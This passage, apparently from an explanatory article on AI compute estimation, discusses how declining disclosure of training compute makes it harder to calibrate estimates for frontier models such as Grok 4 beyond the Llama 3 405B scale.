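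Estimates for the largest AI models lie outside that range. When Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models of known compute, the largest was Llama 3 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4 is 13 times higher. Losing reported values damages the series, as the skeptics say, mainly by making estimates harder to calibrate. Analysts can infer a missing value if they can test their methods on similar models whose compute is known, and each year without disclosures leaves them with fewer such models. A single audited total for a recent leading model would let them test their methods at that scale and correct their estimates for similar models.
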